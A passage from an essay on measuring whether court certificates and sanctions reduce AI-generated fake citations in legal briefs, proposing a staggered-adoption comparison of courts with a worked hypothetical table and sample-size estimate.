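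Being caught and questioned by a judge did not stop her, but she had not yet been fined, and her case alone does not show how often other lawyers repeat the mistake. *Withers* also does not show that earlier sanctions in the same court had failed. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reports that Aycock ordered another lawyer to pay more than $20,000, but the order came in late December 2025, after the lawyers in *Withers* had filed their briefs.

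Certificates might work by reminding lawyers to check just before they file. They also make it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance afterwards. But every lawyer in *Withers* was already certifying, by signing, that they had made a reasonable inquiry, and McClinton had let someone else add his signature. A second certificate on the same page could become just as routine.

Sanctions may also cause under-reliance. Courts punish lawyers who accept false output, but not those who refuse to use a tool that would have found a helpful case. A cautious lawyer can avoid the risk by giving up AI entirely, but her client would pay for the extra hours.

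### Comparing courts that adopt rules at different times

The number of recorded AI errors, including those in Charlotin's database, could be rising even if sanctions and certificates are working. Suppose AI-assisted filings double and courts become 50% more likely to notice a fake case, while a new rule cuts the rate of fake cases per filing by 40%. Recorded errors would still rise by 80% (2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8).

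A better test would compare courts that have adopted a rule with courts that have not yet done so over the same months, so that growing AI use and better tools affect both groups. This is possible because courts have adopted rules at different times. *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) reports that hundreds of judges have issued or amended rules since Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on AI in court filings in 2023.

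Researchers should take a random sample of filings from each court, including those nobody complained about, and look up every citation in a case database. They can then report the number of filings per 1,000 that cite at least one nonexistent case. They should not count sanctions instead, because a court with a new rule may simply look harder for errors.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
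| Courts that adopted a certificate | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Courts that had not yet adopted one | 18 | 30 | +12 |

The number rose in both groups of courts, but by eight fewer per 1,000 in those with a certificate. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the certificate prevented those eight. Researchers would need about 11,000 filings for each of the four figures to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and more if errors cluster among a few lawyers. That is too many briefs for people to read, but software can look up the citations.

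The assumption about trends is the weak point. A judge may adopt a rule because she has just seen several fake citations, and the number would then probably fall even without the rule. Researchers should check whether the two groups followed parallel trends for several months beforehand. A strict rule in one court may also make lawyers more careful in the other courts where they appear, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

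New York could avoid the first problem because its model rule is optional. Judges willing to adopt it could agree to start on randomly assigned dates over a year. The same approach could be used to compare a certificate with a disclosure requirement or with automatic citation checks at filing.

To measure omissions, researchers could take a smaller sample of decided cases, list the authorities the judge relied on, and count how many were missing from each side's brief. The count would be rough, because lawyers sometimes leave out a case on purpose and the judge may have missed one too. If certificates reduced invented cases but left this count unchanged, lawyers would be checking the authorities they cite without searching for others they should consider.
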